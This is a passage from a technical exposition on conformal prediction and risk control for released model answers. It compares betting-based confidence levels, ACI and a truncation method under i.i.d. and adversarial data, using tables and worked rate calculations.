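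This guarantee requires stability, so it does not cover arbitrary sequences. A bet shows only that a confidence level has been safe so far. If an update then makes the model worse, the wealth already accumulated stays above the required amount, and the system keeps releasing bad answers until it restarts the bets. Scheduled restarts limit the damage only if the drift between them is small.

The bets also require check results for the answers that the system withheld. If these results arrived before release, the hospital could withhold every answer that failed, so the method is useful only when the check takes longer than the user can wait.

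In 480 test runs on medical, legal, financial and scientific questions, the failure rate among released answers never exceeded the limit. At each subject's main target, which ranged from 5 to 25 per cent, the system released 29 to 72 per cent of its answers. ACI exceeded the limit in every run at those targets, which is unsurprising because it steers the average towards its target and so is often slightly above it.

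Khosravi and Huo also arranged questions in 16 difficult orders. Their method never exceeded the limit, but in nine cases it did so by releasing no answers. This contradicts their summary, where they describe it as the only method that kept to the limit and kept answering in every case. ACI always kept answering, but it exceeded the limit in 15 of the 16 cases.

The following table orders the main approaches roughly from the most detailed assumptions about the data to none.

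| Approach | What it assumes about the data | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio weights | A known change in the mix of cases, with the same outcomes for each kind | Expected loss on the next case |
| Conformal policy control | A known change in the system's own policy, in a stable world | Expected loss of the next action, apart from instability |
| High-probability policy selection | I.i.d. situations and policies that settle down | Risk of the chosen policy, in most cases, once there are enough data |
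| Bets on each confidence level | Failure rates that stay fairly stable between restarts | Failure rate among released answers at all times, with high probability |
| Fixed weights | Small distances between past cases and the next | Expected loss on the next case, apart from drift |
| Conformal controller | Nothing | Long-run average loss |

### What protection against every sequence costs

If an operator chooses the last row because they are unsure which assumption to trust, its protection can make the system's decisions worse when the data are i.i.d. Gui and colleagues measure this effect for prediction sets.

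They consider procedures that satisfy the following condition for every sequence and every T:

difference between the number of misses and εT ≤ κT^(1−β),

where the difference counts in both directions and κ is a constant of at least 1/2. Dividing by T shows that the error in the miss rate has to shrink like T^(−β). A larger β is a stricter requirement. Constant-step ACI has β = 1, because its total error stays below a constant.

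They then run the procedure on i.i.d. data and compare it with an ideal procedure that knows the distribution and misses with probability exactly ε in every round, given all earlier rounds. The two *disagree* in a round if one set contains the outcome and the other does not. For sets that use thresholds on the same score, the expected number of disagreements equals the gap between the procedure's true miss probability and ε, summed over all rounds. This sum is small only if the miss probability is close to ε in each round, not just on average.

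Gui and colleagues prove that the smallest number of disagreements a procedure can guarantee grows like T^max(1/2, β). When β is at most 1/2, it grows like √T, the same rate as for ordinary split conformal prediction, which gives no protection against arbitrary sequences. The protection therefore worsens the rate only when β exceeds 1/2, and the rate then gets worse as β increases.

The change comes at 1/2 because of the ordinary variation in random counts. With a target of 10 per cent and 10,000 rounds, the ideal procedure misses 1,000 outcomes on average, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 30. With κ = 1 and β = 0.5, the condition allows a difference of 100, which the ideal procedure will hardly ever exceed. With β = 0.7, it allows a difference of only 16, which the ideal procedure often exceeds by chance.

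A procedure that stays within the limit must therefore compensate by giving sets that are too large after an unlucky run of misses and too small after a lucky run. If the limit is b misses, the ideal count takes about b²/0.09 rounds to stray that far. Each time, the procedure has to change roughly b outcomes to bring the count back, so it makes about 0.09T/b changes in total. With b equal to T^(1−β), this total is proportional to T^β.

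Even without such a limit, no procedure can avoid disagreements of order √T, because it has to learn the distribution from the data. Learning accounts for the larger share of the disagreements when β is below 1/2, and compensating does when β is above 1/2.

ACI produces more disagreements than necessary. To satisfy the condition for a given β below 1, it can use step sizes that shrink like 1/t^(1−β). On i.i.d. data, its threshold then fluctuates around the correct value by about the square root of the step size. If the scores are distributed reasonably evenly, summing these fluctuations over the rounds shows that the number of disagreements grows like T^((1+β)/2). The next table shows the effect of increasing the number of rounds a hundredfold.

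| β | Allowed difference after 10,000 rounds (κ = 1) | Growth of the fewest possible disagreements | Growth of ACI's disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 631 | 10 times | 20 times |
| 0.5 | 100 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.7 | 16 | 25 times | 50 times |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 63 times | 79 times |

At β = 1, even the best procedure disagrees with the ideal one in a fixed share of rounds, however long it runs. Getting the 1/T rate that makes the bounds for ACI and similar controllers attractive therefore means accepting this disagreement when the data are well behaved.

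The increase in disagreements depends on having strict limits both above and below the target number of misses, and a robot needs only an upper limit on breaches. Gui and colleagues show that when the two limits differ, the looser one determines how fast disagreements grow. A procedure can keep misses below a very strict upper limit and still have disagreements of order √T, provided it is allowed to make about √T fewer misses than the target. It can be slightly too cautious early on and build up a reserve of unused misses to offset later bad luck. Over 10,000 rounds, a reserve of 100 misses amounts to one percentage point of extra coverage.

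A simple method called *truncation* achieves the best possible rate. It uses ordinary split conformal sets and keeps a count of misses. Suppose that the limit is currently 50 misses above or below the target:

- If another miss would take the excess above 50, the method outputs the set of all outcomes, which can't miss.
- If another hit would take the shortfall above 50, it outputs the empty set, which always misses.
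- Otherwise, it outputs the ordinary conformal set.

The count therefore never exceeds the limit, whatever the data. If the data are i.i.d. and β is below 1/2, the expected effect of these interventions on the ideal procedure is bounded by a constant that does not depend on the number of rounds. ACI, by contrast, changes its threshold after every observation.

Gui and colleagues confirmed the rates in 500 simulated runs of 250,000 rounds each. With β = 0.3, truncation hardly ever changed an outcome. ACI accumulated disagreements faster than truncation at β = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, even though it started at the correct threshold.

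Truncation may still be a worse choice than ACI when conditions change. Suppose that after a shift the ordinary conformal sets miss 20 per cent of outcomes instead of 10. The excess rises until it reaches the limit. From then on, the method has to output the set of all outcomes in about half the rounds to bring the miss rate back to 10 per cent, until the conformal sets adapt to the new data. ACI would enlarge its sets after each miss and might soon find a suitable size. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep the sets informative during drift while meeting a strict long-run limit on every sequence.
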